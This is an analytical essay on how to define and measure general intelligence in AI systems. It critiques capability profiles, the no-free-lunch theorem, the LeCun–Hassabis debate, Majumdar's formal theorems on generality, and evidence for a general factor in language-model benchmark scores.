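| On-the-spot reasoning | GPT-5 gets 7 of 10 points | GPT-5 gets 0 of 1 for working out a rule from feedback | No result | Top models score 15 to 40 points lower on a visual IQ test with images than with text descriptions | The best models reach gold-medal scores at olympiads by thinking for hours |
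| Long-term memory storage | GPT-5 gets 0 of 10 points | Models learn nothing lasting after training | Nothing carries over from one session to the next | No result | Long inputs can replace memory for a while, at high cost |

GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning fill only the first cell of the first row. They don't show that top models did much worse when the same puzzles came as images, or that the best olympiad results took hours. A buyer who needs quick answers about scanned diagrams would care more about the cells for image input and time than about the 7 points.

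Someone could fill the empty transfer cell by training a system on one kind of puzzle and testing whether it then learns another kind faster. The robustness cell for storage is also empty, but it isn't worth filling until the system can store something, because a score of zero can't fall when a tester rewords the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword their questions in order to catch companies that have trained their models on the tests. Rewording helps to show whether a score is genuine, but a model earns no separate points for robustness.

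### Where the two divisions overlap

Some items on the ability lists are really kinds of behaviour. Long-term memory storage is the most important of these because it seems very similar to adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the capability to "continually learn new information".

Adaptation and storage aren't quite the same. Suppose an assistant gets a new invoice format right after ten corrections on Monday but has forgotten it by Tuesday. It meets Majumdar's adaptation condition, which covers only performance after practice, but fails the storage test. Another assistant might recite all ten corrections on Tuesday and still get the format wrong, because it has stored the information without learning to do the task.

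Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory in a similar way. They count it as a failure of learning if a system can recall old facts but can't take in new ones, and as a failure of memory if it takes in a fact and later loses it. They concede that the two may be hard to separate in a test. Still, the storage domain covers retention, which Bieger and colleagues wanted to measure and Majumdar's axioms omit. A complete account of adaptation would need both learning and retention.

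Speed overlaps with resource limits. Hendrycks and colleagues follow CHC theory in treating it as an ability, and give it 10 points. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it also depends on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring response speed for every faculty. In the table above, that would make speed part of a column instead of a row. Their approach seems better for machines, since a company can make a model faster by running it on better chips without changing its knowledge or reasoning.

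The two approaches conflict over tools. Majumdar requires a general system to do better with tools than without them. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses web search to make up for unreliable recall, because the search hides a weakness. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Office workers mostly care whether an assistant gets the date of a contract right, while a researcher studying its memory needs to know whether it recalled the date or looked it up.

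### Whether human categories fit machines

The main objection to these profiles is that their categories come from psychologists' studies of people. CHC's broad abilities describe how people's test scores vary, and the abilities of a machine with a very different design may group differently. A memory test might also measure different things in a machine and a person.

Khoja and Hiscott give an example, though they don't present it as an objection. An engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI grid puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse on them. They conclude that the models' remaining trouble with such puzzles may lie in perception, not reasoning. If so, some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning in the profile should count against vision instead. The larger grid would make hardly any difference to most people, so a psychologist testing them would have no reason to worry about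 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. They also argue that testing narrow abilities makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses. The first point is a good reason to use human abilities as a checklist for human-level AI, but it doesn't show that those abilities are what make a system general. A blind historian would lose most of the 10 points for visual processing and further points for visual working memory, but few people would call her less generally intelligent.

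The list by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't always follow the human standard either. It gives up to 3 points for generating images and short videos, but Burnell and colleagues cite "native image generation" as something that AI systems can do and humans can't. They also say that existing frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, it is hard to know how many well-educated adults would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say the top score represents someone who has mastered every tested area, rather than anyone with a degree.

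Burnell and colleagues concede more to the objection. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will certainly develop abilities their list doesn't cover. They therefore describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. For example, they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those mechanisms may be specific to human brains. They also treat reading text as a separate form of perception, because language models receive text directly instead of seeing it on a page. They say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, which handles the case of the blind historian better than giving vision a fixed number of points.

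This makes their list less dependent on human biology, but it doesn't establish that scores on it will predict how machines perform at work. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show this. They expect, for instance, that a system that can't plan would struggle with long jobs with many steps. One could test that by asking a system that fails a planning test to organise a three-week office move. If it did the job well with no more help than other systems, the planning test would be measuring an ability that people need for such jobs but this machine doesn't.

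## Whether generality depends on the choice of tasks

Every account so far requires a choice about tasks, whether of a distribution, a reference machine, a difficulty scale or a list of abilities. People usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s, to argue that no definition could avoid this choice.

### Three answers and one guess

Suppose an office sorts payment requests by whether the supplier is known or new and whether the sum is small or large. Each of the four kinds of request either needs a manager's approval or doesn't. An assistant has seen the right answer for three kinds and must guess the fourth.

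| Request | Needs approval? |
|---|---|
| Known supplier, small sum | No |
| Known supplier, large sum | Yes |
| New supplier, small sum | No |
| New supplier, large sum | ? |

Two complete tables fit the first three answers, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". Most people would guess "yes", because the size of the sum determines the answer in the first three rows, but that guess is right in only one of the two tables. An assistant that guessed against the pattern would also be right in one. The same is true for each of the other seven ways the first three answers could have come out, so every rule for guessing the last answer is right in 8 of the 16 possible tables.

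David Wolpert proved the general version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it hasn't seen if all yes-or-no problems count equally. Under a related theorem that doesn't average over problems, every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner would do perfectly.

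Majumdar's objection to defining AGI as something that "can learn anything" is based on this result. Whether each kind of problem needs its own specially built learner depends on which problems actually come up, so the result alone doesn't justify that further conclusion, though many people draw it.

### Problems with short descriptions

Counting all 16 tables equally is the same as deciding each answer by a coin flip, and earlier flips give no information about the next one, whether there have been three or a million.

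Data made this way almost never has a short description. Goldblum and colleagues measure description length with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, which Legg and Hutter's formula also uses. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least $k$ bits shorter than itself is at most $2^{1-k}$. For a saving of 20 bits, that is about one in 500,000.

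Real data differs from coin flips, and a trained model can be used to show this. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time. With a suitable code, each answer then takes about 0.15 bits to record, instead of 1 bit in a plain list. For 10,000 answers, that is about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000. If the model itself can be described in fewer than about 8,400 bits, the model and the coded answers together are shorter than the list, so the answers were almost certainly not coin flips. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on tabular datasets and with image networks on two standard image collections. They compressed most of the tabular datasets and both image collections to far less than the length of a plain list.

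They then studied inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to expect some patterns more than others. In one experiment, they converted each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into a small image, with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. They still predicted well, even though those patterns had no meaning in these images. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, number sequences produced by formulas of different lengths. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured short formulas more strongly.

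GPT-3 could have learned that preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated sequences with copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, whose internal settings were still random. These copies too produced simple repeating patterns far more often than complicated ones, so some of the preference comes from the design of the network.

The theorem also seems to require a person to choose the right learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer that one could simply try many learners on held-out examples and keep the best. Even with 100 million candidates and 20,000 held-out examples, they say, the winner's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out examples, with a probability above 99%. Their formula gives an even smaller gap:

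$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^8 + \ln 100}{2 \times 20{,}000}} \approx 0.024$$

If later examples come from the same source, this guarantees that the winner will do about as well on them as it did in the trial, but not that any of the 100 million is good.

These results are strong evidence that one kind of learner suits many kinds of problem, but the networks learned each table separately, so the experiment doesn't show that one trained system could handle all the tables at once. People had also chosen to collect these datasets, presumably because they hoped to predict something from them. And a pattern with a short description isn't always learnable. A good cipher is a short program with a short key, yet its output looks random to anyone who has neither the key nor an enormous amount of computing power. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models,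 do a limited amount of computing per input and so can't carry out many simple procedures.

Their reply to the no-free-lunch theorem makes generality's dependence on the choice of tasks much less troubling, but doesn't remove it. A learner that expects simple patterns will do well on a large share of the problems people give it, even though it will do badly on most possible problems.

### LeCun against Hassabis

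Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He had made the same point earlier at an event in Paris, where he also said that Meta disliked the term AGI and called its own aim Advanced Machine Intelligence, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

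Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that anyone who calls people general has first defined generality by what people can do. Evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and these feel easy even though engineers find them very hard to build. Chess feels hard, but an ordinary computer can play it far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore say that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. People also can't find their way by echolocation, though some animals can.

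Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He argued that a system with this kind of design can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right" without giving reasons, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

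Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they doubt is obvious, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

Both sides can be right. Hassabis says that for a given task, some budget would be enough to learn it, while Goldfeder and colleagues say that no fixed budget is enough for every task. A short argument shows that this limit on fixed budgets applies to every learner. If the learner is a computer program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s and spends at most a minute on each guess, a second program can run it and print the opposite of each guess. The second program's sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong. A learner with two minutes per guess might predict that sequence correctly,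 but the same method produces another that it gets entirely wrong.

The comparison with Turing machines is weaker than it sounds because it is about running programs rather than learning them. A laptop approximates a Turing machine in the same sense, limited only by memory and running time, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns.

Hassabis has a better argument that doesn't depend on Turing. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of transfer on an enormous scale. Goldfeder and colleagues don't really deny it, since they describe people as able to do or quickly learn a wide range of things. Carlsen plays chess worse than a computer, but that doesn't count against this argument either, because generality concerns how many different things he could do or learn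 rather than how well he plays one game.

The "tiny sliver" argument fails for a different reason. Just 20 yes-or-no features distinguish about a million kinds of request, and the number of ways to label them all has more than 300,000 digits. No physical machine can learn more than a tiny share of those labellings. By that standard, Carlsen, a thermostat and the most capable AI that could be built are all about equally narrow, so falling short of it is no evidence that humans are specialised compared with anything else.

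Much of the dispute is therefore about which tasks the word "general" refers to. LeCun is right that nobody is general if the word means being able to do every computable task within a fixed budget. But people rarely mean that, and Hassabis has the better case for the tasks humans have wanted to do since the Stone Age.

### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy $E$ equally among $n$ tasks, each task gets $E/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. They conclude that a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads its energy over infinitely many.

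This assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. Suppose an assistant needs 10 hours to learn each office job from nothing, but could instead spend 50 hours on the company's rulebook and then learn each job in one hour. With 500 hours, it could learn 50 jobs the first way and 450 the second. Both numbers are finite, so the argument still applies as long as every new job takes some minimum time to learn. But sometimes there is no minimum. If each job took half as long to learn as the one before, starting at 10 hours, the assistant could learn any number of jobs in less than 20 hours. Arithmetic comes close to this, since a child who has learned column addition can add any two numbers that fit on the page.

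A claim of generality doesn't usually require success on infinitely many tasks. Majumdar assumes that every task in the family has a finite description, so the tasks can be put in a list, though the list may be endless. Their probabilities add up to 1, so some finite number of tasks must account for at least 90% of the total. If the first task comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth and so on, the first four account for almost 94%. A system with a tolerance of 10% can ignore the rest. The finite number might be impractically large, but that depends on the distribution, not on the family being infinite.

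Tests of transfer address the empirical question of how much tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure. They add that it can also harm performance, an effect known as negative transfer, when tasks compete for the same capacity in a network or require opposite changes to its settings. Some large models avoid this by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works, but it also allows a single system to be broad.

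Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger point about planning, where even the simplified problems that researchers study become intractable in the worst case. A planner that only has to deal with warehouses can exploit the regularities of warehouses, but no shared structure will make planning easy in every environment. They are right that there is no reason to expect breadth across arbitrary environments to take little computation, though breadth across similar environments still could.

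### Relativity and fragility

Majumdar tries to settle these matters by proof. His first theorem, the "relativity of generality", is that the same system can be general under one task distribution and not under another.

He proves it with two distributions that each contain a single task. The system does one task well and the other badly, and he sets the thresholds between the two scores. The proof works for breadth, but a general system must meet nine conditions, and a high score on one task doesn't show, for instance, that earlier experience raised the score. A single-task test also has little to do with generality.

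A less extreme example repairs the proof. Suppose an office system passes 92 of 100 equally likely jobs, the tolerance for failure is 10%, and the system meets all the other conditions. If the eight jobs it fails come to make up 15% of requests, it fails the breadth condition, although nobody has changed the system, the thresholds or the list of jobs. The theorem is therefore true. But Majumdar overstates the case when he argues that a verdict must change because the system's average changes with the distribution. If the required average is 0.7, a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 does not change the verdict.

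In the second theorem, on fragility, Majumdar claims that if a system fails any task, "arbitrarily small" shifts in the distribution of tasks can make it fail the breadth condition. The size of a shift is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which for a list of tasks is the sum of all the increases in the tasks' shares. If travel bookings rise from 10% to 14% of requests and invoices fall from 20% to 16%, the distance is 4 percentage points.

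His proof mixes a failed task into the distribution:

$$\mu' = (1-\eta)\,\mu + \eta\,\delta_{\rm bad}$$

Here $\mu$ is the old distribution, $\delta_{\rm bad}$ always selects the failed task, and $\eta$ is that task's share of the mixture. The system now fails with probability at least $\eta$, so it fails the breadth condition if $\eta$ is larger than the tolerance. The proof therefore doesn't cover small shifts. With a tolerance of 10%, it applies only if the failed task makes up more than 10% of the mixture.

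The shift in the task mix needed to break the breadth condition depends on how close the system's failure rate already is to the tolerance. A shift of $d$ percentage points can't raise the failure rate by more than $d$ points. If a system fails 4% of the time and the tolerance is 10%, no shift of 6 points or less can break the condition. Arbitrarily small shifts can break it only if the system already fails exactly as often as the tolerance allows. Majumdar writes in an appendix that tiny changes to the mix of instructions can "concentrate mass" on a language model's weak areas, but a change of one point can move only one point of probability there.

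The theorem does identify a practical danger, because 6 points isn't much. Suppose the only job the assistant can't do is booking foreign travel, which makes up 4% of requests. If the company opens an office abroad and that share rises to 11%, the assistant no longer meets the breadth condition. Other conditions may have a smaller margin. In the example of a hundred office jobs, the engineers reduced the number that suffered from rewording to ten, exactly the tolerance, so any shift towards those ten jobs would break the condition.

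### Performance in the worst case

Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns a finite family of tasks and every possible distribution over it. A system's lowest average, over all those distributions, equals its score on its worst task:

$$\min_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\big] = \min_{j}\, \Pi(\tau_j, A; B)$$

This is correct, because the least favourable distribution always selects the worst task. But he wrongly infers that no definition of AGI can require a system's average to exceed a fixed threshold under every distribution. Such a definition can be written from his equation, because a system meets that requirement if it reaches the threshold on every task in the family. An assistant that scores at least 0.7 on all hundred jobs will average at least 0.7 however often each job comes up.

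Elsewhere Majumdar admits that such a standard is well defined but sensibly declines to use it, because someone could ruin any system's result by adding one impossible task. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a claim of generality always needs a distribution. If the system succeeds at every task in the family, the claim doesn't need one, though someone still has to specify the family.

### Two mistakes about transfer

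Majumdar's theorem on transfer concerns a system that has practised on $n$ tasks, which together form the dataset $D$. Its average score on those tasks may be misleading, because it may have memorised them. The theorem limits how misleading it can be:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true average} - \text{average on the practice tasks}]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\, I(A_D; D)}{n}}$$

The mutual information $I(A_D; D)$ measures how much one could learn about the practice tasks by examining the trained system $A_D$. When it is small, the system's practice score is a reliable guide to its performance on new tasks. The limit is loose for a system that has memorised all its practice tasks, because one could learn a great deal about them by examining it.

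This is a standard result, but it limits the error in measuring performance, not the amount of transfer. Majumdar's corollary states that if the mutual information is small, the gains a tester observes can't reliably establish a large true gain. This is backwards, because the theorem implies that small mutual information makes the practice score more trustworthy.

Suppose a company always writes the day before the month, while a new assistant reads the month first and scores 0.4 on every job. One practice job is enough to correct the habit, and the assistant then scores 0.9 on every job. It ends up the same whichever jobs it practised on, so examining it reveals nothing about those jobs, and the mutual information between the assistant and its practice jobs is zero. The theorem correctly implies that its practice score matches its true average, since both are 0.9. But the corollary implies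 that we should distrust the gain of 0.5, even though the assistant did improve by that much on every job.

The same example refutes a lemma in Majumdar's appendix, which he offers as support for the theorem:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\Pi(\tau, A_{\rm pre}; B)] - \mathbb{E}[\Pi(\tau, A_{\rm scratch}; B)]\,\big| \le \sqrt{2\, I(\tau; D)}$$

The left side is the benefit of earlier experience, and the right side is the mutual information between the new task $\tau$ and the practice tasks. When the tester draws each task independently, as the transfer condition requires, the practice tasks carry no information about the next one, so the right side is zero and the lemma implies that experience never helps. The transfer condition also requires experience to help, so if the lemma were true, no system could be general. But the assistant that learned the date format gained 0.5 from tasks drawn this way,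 which contradicts the lemma.

The lemma makes the wrong comparison. Mutual information can limit how much it matters that the practice tasks came paired with this particular new task instead of an unrelated one, but it does not limit the benefit of having practised at all. Practice can help because many tasks have something in common, such as a date format, even if no task helps to predict which one comes next.

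### Robustness

The robustness theorem contains a simpler error. Majumdar assumes that some alteration on the tester's list lowers performance too much on a share of tasks greater than zero, and concludes that the system isn't robust, whatever the tolerance. If $e$ is that share and $\delta_{\rm rb}$ the tolerance, his proof runs

$$1 - e < 1 \le 1 - \delta_{\rm rb}$$

The last step is true only if the tolerance is zero. If the tolerance is 10% and rewording harms 3 tasks in 100, the system still meets the condition, which requires only 90% of tasks to be unharmed. The conclusion follows if $e$ is larger than $\delta_{\rm rb}$, but then the theorem only repeats the definition of robustness.

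There is still a sound reason to think that no imperfect system is robust to every alteration, because one possible alteration replaces every request with a task the system can't do. A claim of robustness therefore has to list the alterations it covers. The same problem arises when the family of tasks includes an impossible one.

### What a tester can find out

Majumdar also claims that a tester can't reliably determine from a finite test whether a system is general without knowing something about the task distribution in advance. He argues that for any number of test tasks and any rule for reaching a verdict, there are two distributions, one on which the system is general and one on which it isn't, such that the rule is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

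In his proof, the system never fails on the first distribution. The second is the same except that a task the system fails makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of it, which must exceed the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and $\varepsilon$ is 10%. A tester could draw 30 tasks and reject the system if the failed task appears. On the first distribution, this tester never makes a mistake. On the second, the sample misses the failed task with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the tester correctly rejects the system about 96% of the time.

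The proof goes wrong in its final step. Let $p$ be the tester's chance of accepting the system on the first distribution, and $q$ the chance of rejecting it on the second. Majumdar's own inequality gives

$$p + q \le 1 + p\,\big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n\big)$$

He drops the second term on the right and writes $p + q \le 1$. In the example, $p + q$ is about 1.96.

Systems close to the tolerance are hard to judge. A tester needs to draw roughly 2,400 tasks to tell a system that fails 9% of tasks from one that fails 11%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 9.9% from 10.1% takes about 240,000. No fixed number of draws is enough for every system, because a system's failure rate can be arbitrarily close to the tolerance. A tester can still judge systems far from the tolerance, just as pollsters can call an election that isn't close.

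All this assumes that the tester draws tasks from the distribution the claim is about. An office that tests an assistant on a sample of last year's requests learns how often it would fail on those requests. The office can't learn what next year's requests will be like by drawing a larger sample, and this uncertainty is more serious than any the theorem addresses.

### Certification and Rice's theorem

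Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no computer program can determine from a system's code, for every system, whether it is general. He concludes that a system can't certify its own generality, and that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they rely on such certificates.

He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can always determine from another program's code whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "paid". We could take any program that prints nothing and add an instruction at the end to print "paid". The new program would print the word exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could be used to determine which programs finish. Alan Turing proved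 in 1936 that no program can do that in general.

The argument depends on programs that might run for ever, but Majumdar considers only systems that stay within a budget. If the family has a hundred tasks and the budget allows an hour for each, a tester can stop each run after an hour and have all the scores needed to check the breadth condition within a hundred hours. Testing the other conditions takes more runs, such as runs on pairs of tasks or altered tasks, but the number of runs is finite if the list of alterations is finite. If the system makes random choices, the tester can work through every sequence of choices that fits within the budget. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would end, so Rice's theorem, which is about questions that no amount of time can settle, doesn't apply.

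In his appendix, Majumdar tries to connect resource limits to Rice's theorem by treating a system that exceeds its limits as a computation that never ends. But an evaluator can time the system and record a failure when the time limit passes.

Even if the family of tasks is infinite, a tester who can compute how likely each task is can find the system's success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point by running it on enough tasks to cover 99.9% of the probability. Running it on more tasks narrows the range further, so the tester can eventually determine whether the system meets the tolerance for breadth, except perhaps when it is exactly at the tolerance.

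Even if Rice's theorem applied, it would rule out only a method that is right about *every* system, which a self-improving AI doesn't need. The AI could adopt only the new versions of itself that it manages to verify and discard the rest, including some good ones. The practical obstacle is time, because a system that has an hour for each task can't check its performance on a hundred tasks in an hour. That is a good reason to doubt a system's quick assessment of itself, but it isn't a limit on what computers can decide.

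### How exactly the tasks must be named

The theorem on relativity still holds after these checks, but a claim of generality need not specify its tasks exactly. Majumdar allows a claim to name a class of distributions instead of a single one, and the corrected version of his fragility theorem shows how large the class can be. If a system fails a share $f$ of tasks and the tolerance is $\delta$, it meets the breadth condition under every distribution within $\delta - f$ of the one in the test. For the assistant that fails 4% of the time, two offices whose workloads differ by less than 6 points can rely on the same result.

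Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors", because forecasters don't specify which tasks they mean. Many don't, but a forecaster can fix this by naming a test, as Khoja did when he forecast scores on the ten domains.

His reasoning is stronger when he applies it to safety. Suppose an assistant breaks a rule only in response to one strange request, which makes up a thousandth of the requests in a test. The assistant would pass with almost any tolerance, and ordinary changes in the office's workload would hardly affect the result. But someone who wanted it to break the rule could send that request every time, which would shift the distribution by almost 100 percentage points, more than any margin could cover. When an opponent chooses the tasks, the relevant measure is the system's performance on its worst task.

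## Whether the parts rise and fall together

After choosing the tasks, a tester still has to decide how many properties to measure. If breadth, adaptation, transfer and robustness always rose and fell together across systems, a tester could measure one and predict the rest. Generality might still be a composite of these properties, but treating it as one would make little difference in practice.

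Parts can rise and fall together without being equally good. Suppose every assistant's robustness score is 0.3 below its breadth score. An assistant that scores 0.8 for breadth then scores 0.5 for robustness, which is below a pass mark of 0.6. The tester can predict this failure from the breadth score alone, but only because the gap is the same for every assistant. Testers need data to find out whether real gaps are that steady, and psychologists have been collecting similar data about people for more than a century.

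### Spearman's correlations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and measure it with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that high scores on one test don't tend to go with high or low scores on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They add that researchers have also found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

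Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis can show how well one hidden variable, or factor, could account for a set of correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlations are then 0.56 between arithmetic and vocabulary, 0.48 between arithmetic and puzzles, and 0.42 between vocabulary and puzzles. A researcher sees only these correlations and works backwards. For arithmetic,

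$$\text{loading}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

which gives a loading of 0.8. The squared loading is the share of the differences in people's arithmetic scores, or variance, that the factor accounts for. The three shares are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so on average the factor accounts for about 50% of the variance. In human samples the figure is typically 40 to 50%.

One factor can fit many sets of three tests perfectly, so a good fit with three tests is weak evidence, but a fourth test provides a real check. If spelling has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product each time. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168. In practice, spelling and vocabulary both depend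 on reading, so their correlation would probably be higher than 0.35, and the researcher would need a second factor.

Some studies use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. The first component is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. Its share of the variance tends to be higher than a factor's, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Even with five unrelated tests, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance.

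### One cause, shared processes or mutual help

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical pattern, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a single capacity that causes the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen thought of it as processing speed or neural efficiency. Other psychologists accept the pattern but reject the single cause.

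Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose the mind has a hundred independent processes and each test uses a random fifty. Any two tests will share about twenty-five, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten tests, probably no process is common to all of them, but factor analysis would still find a strong general factor. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed an account of this kind, process overlap theory, in 2016.

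Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more vocabulary, which makes the next book easier. Suppose two skills start out unrelated, but each gets a boost equal to a quarter of the other's final level. Across children, the final levels will have a correlation of 0.47, even without an inborn general ability.

If abilities grow in this way, the general factor, g, summarizes the scores but does not cause them. Van der Maas and colleagues argued this in 2014, and Krakauer cites a 2019 paper by Savi and colleagues for the same view, that g is an index of the system. Similarly, a consumer price index rises when bread gets more expensive, but it does not cause the increase. On this reading, g is a compensatory composite, and the choice of tests to include is partly practical.

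All three accounts can produce correlations of about 0.5, so the correlations don't show which one is right. The accounts differ on what happens if someone improves one ability. Practice at one test would not affect a single underlying cause, but if the abilities help each other, its benefit would slowly spread to the others. Such experiments are difficult with children but much easier with language models, which engineers can copy and retrain.

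### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as test-takers. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as everyday reasoning, school mathematics, history, law and health. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73.

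The initial model, based on CHC theory, placed four groups of abilities under the general factor, but it gave negative variances, which are impossible. Exploratory analysis then led to a model with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor is therefore well supported, but the rest of the structure was fitted after the fact.

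Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's data cover 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores are missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

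Krakauer compares his results with the 66% from the larger study, but a component and a factor aren't like for like. Twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73 must have a first component of at least

$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.73}{12} \approx 75\%$$

so the two studies are closer than they look.

These correlations are higher than those for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. For the six shortest tests alone, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than the human figure.

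Gignac and a colleague propose defining AGI by the positive manifold instead of by a human level of ability. But a positive manifold is a pattern of correlations across a group of systems, so a single model can't have one. A model that gets nearly everything wrong also contributes to the pattern just as much as one that gets nearly everything right. The general factor can help rank models, but it can't establish that any of them is general.

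### Newer models, bigger models and easier tests

Benchmark scores could also rise together simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose models from 2023 score about 40 on both law and coding, and models from 2025 score about 80 on both. The correlation across all of them will be high, even if the models that are best at coding in each year are no better than the others at law. Krakauer checked this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

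Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who collects more or better text will usually improve a model's law, medicine and coding at once. Benchmark scores would then correlate even if the model used separate processes for each subject. Krakauer raises this possibility, but he can't test it with his data. Shared training data also affects the 591 models, since many models on Hugging Face are altered or merged versions of others. Ilić and Gignac removed models of the same size with similar names, but two models with different names can derive from the same original.

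In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor partly reflects model size, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. On 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance that size alone would predict.

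Kearns then compared several factor models. In the ordinary one, a dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and rescales the scores, had two large factors that explained 41% and 36%. A third model, which rescales the scores but leaves out size, gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Kearns concludes that separating size from ability removes a misleading dominant factor, but the rescaling broke up that factor, since leaving out size barely changed the split. The number of large factors in this data therefore depends on how one scales the scores.

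Abilities may also rise together because models get larger. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. If adding parameters improves performance in law, algebra and coding, those abilities do rise together, and size is one of the causes.

Krakauer claims that the general factor has started to weaken. For four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding, he divided the models by release date.

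| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks this happened because AI companies stopped building similar models and began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning. The last figure can't support that, because if four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would typically capture about 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer himself says in an appendix that four models are too few for his significance test.

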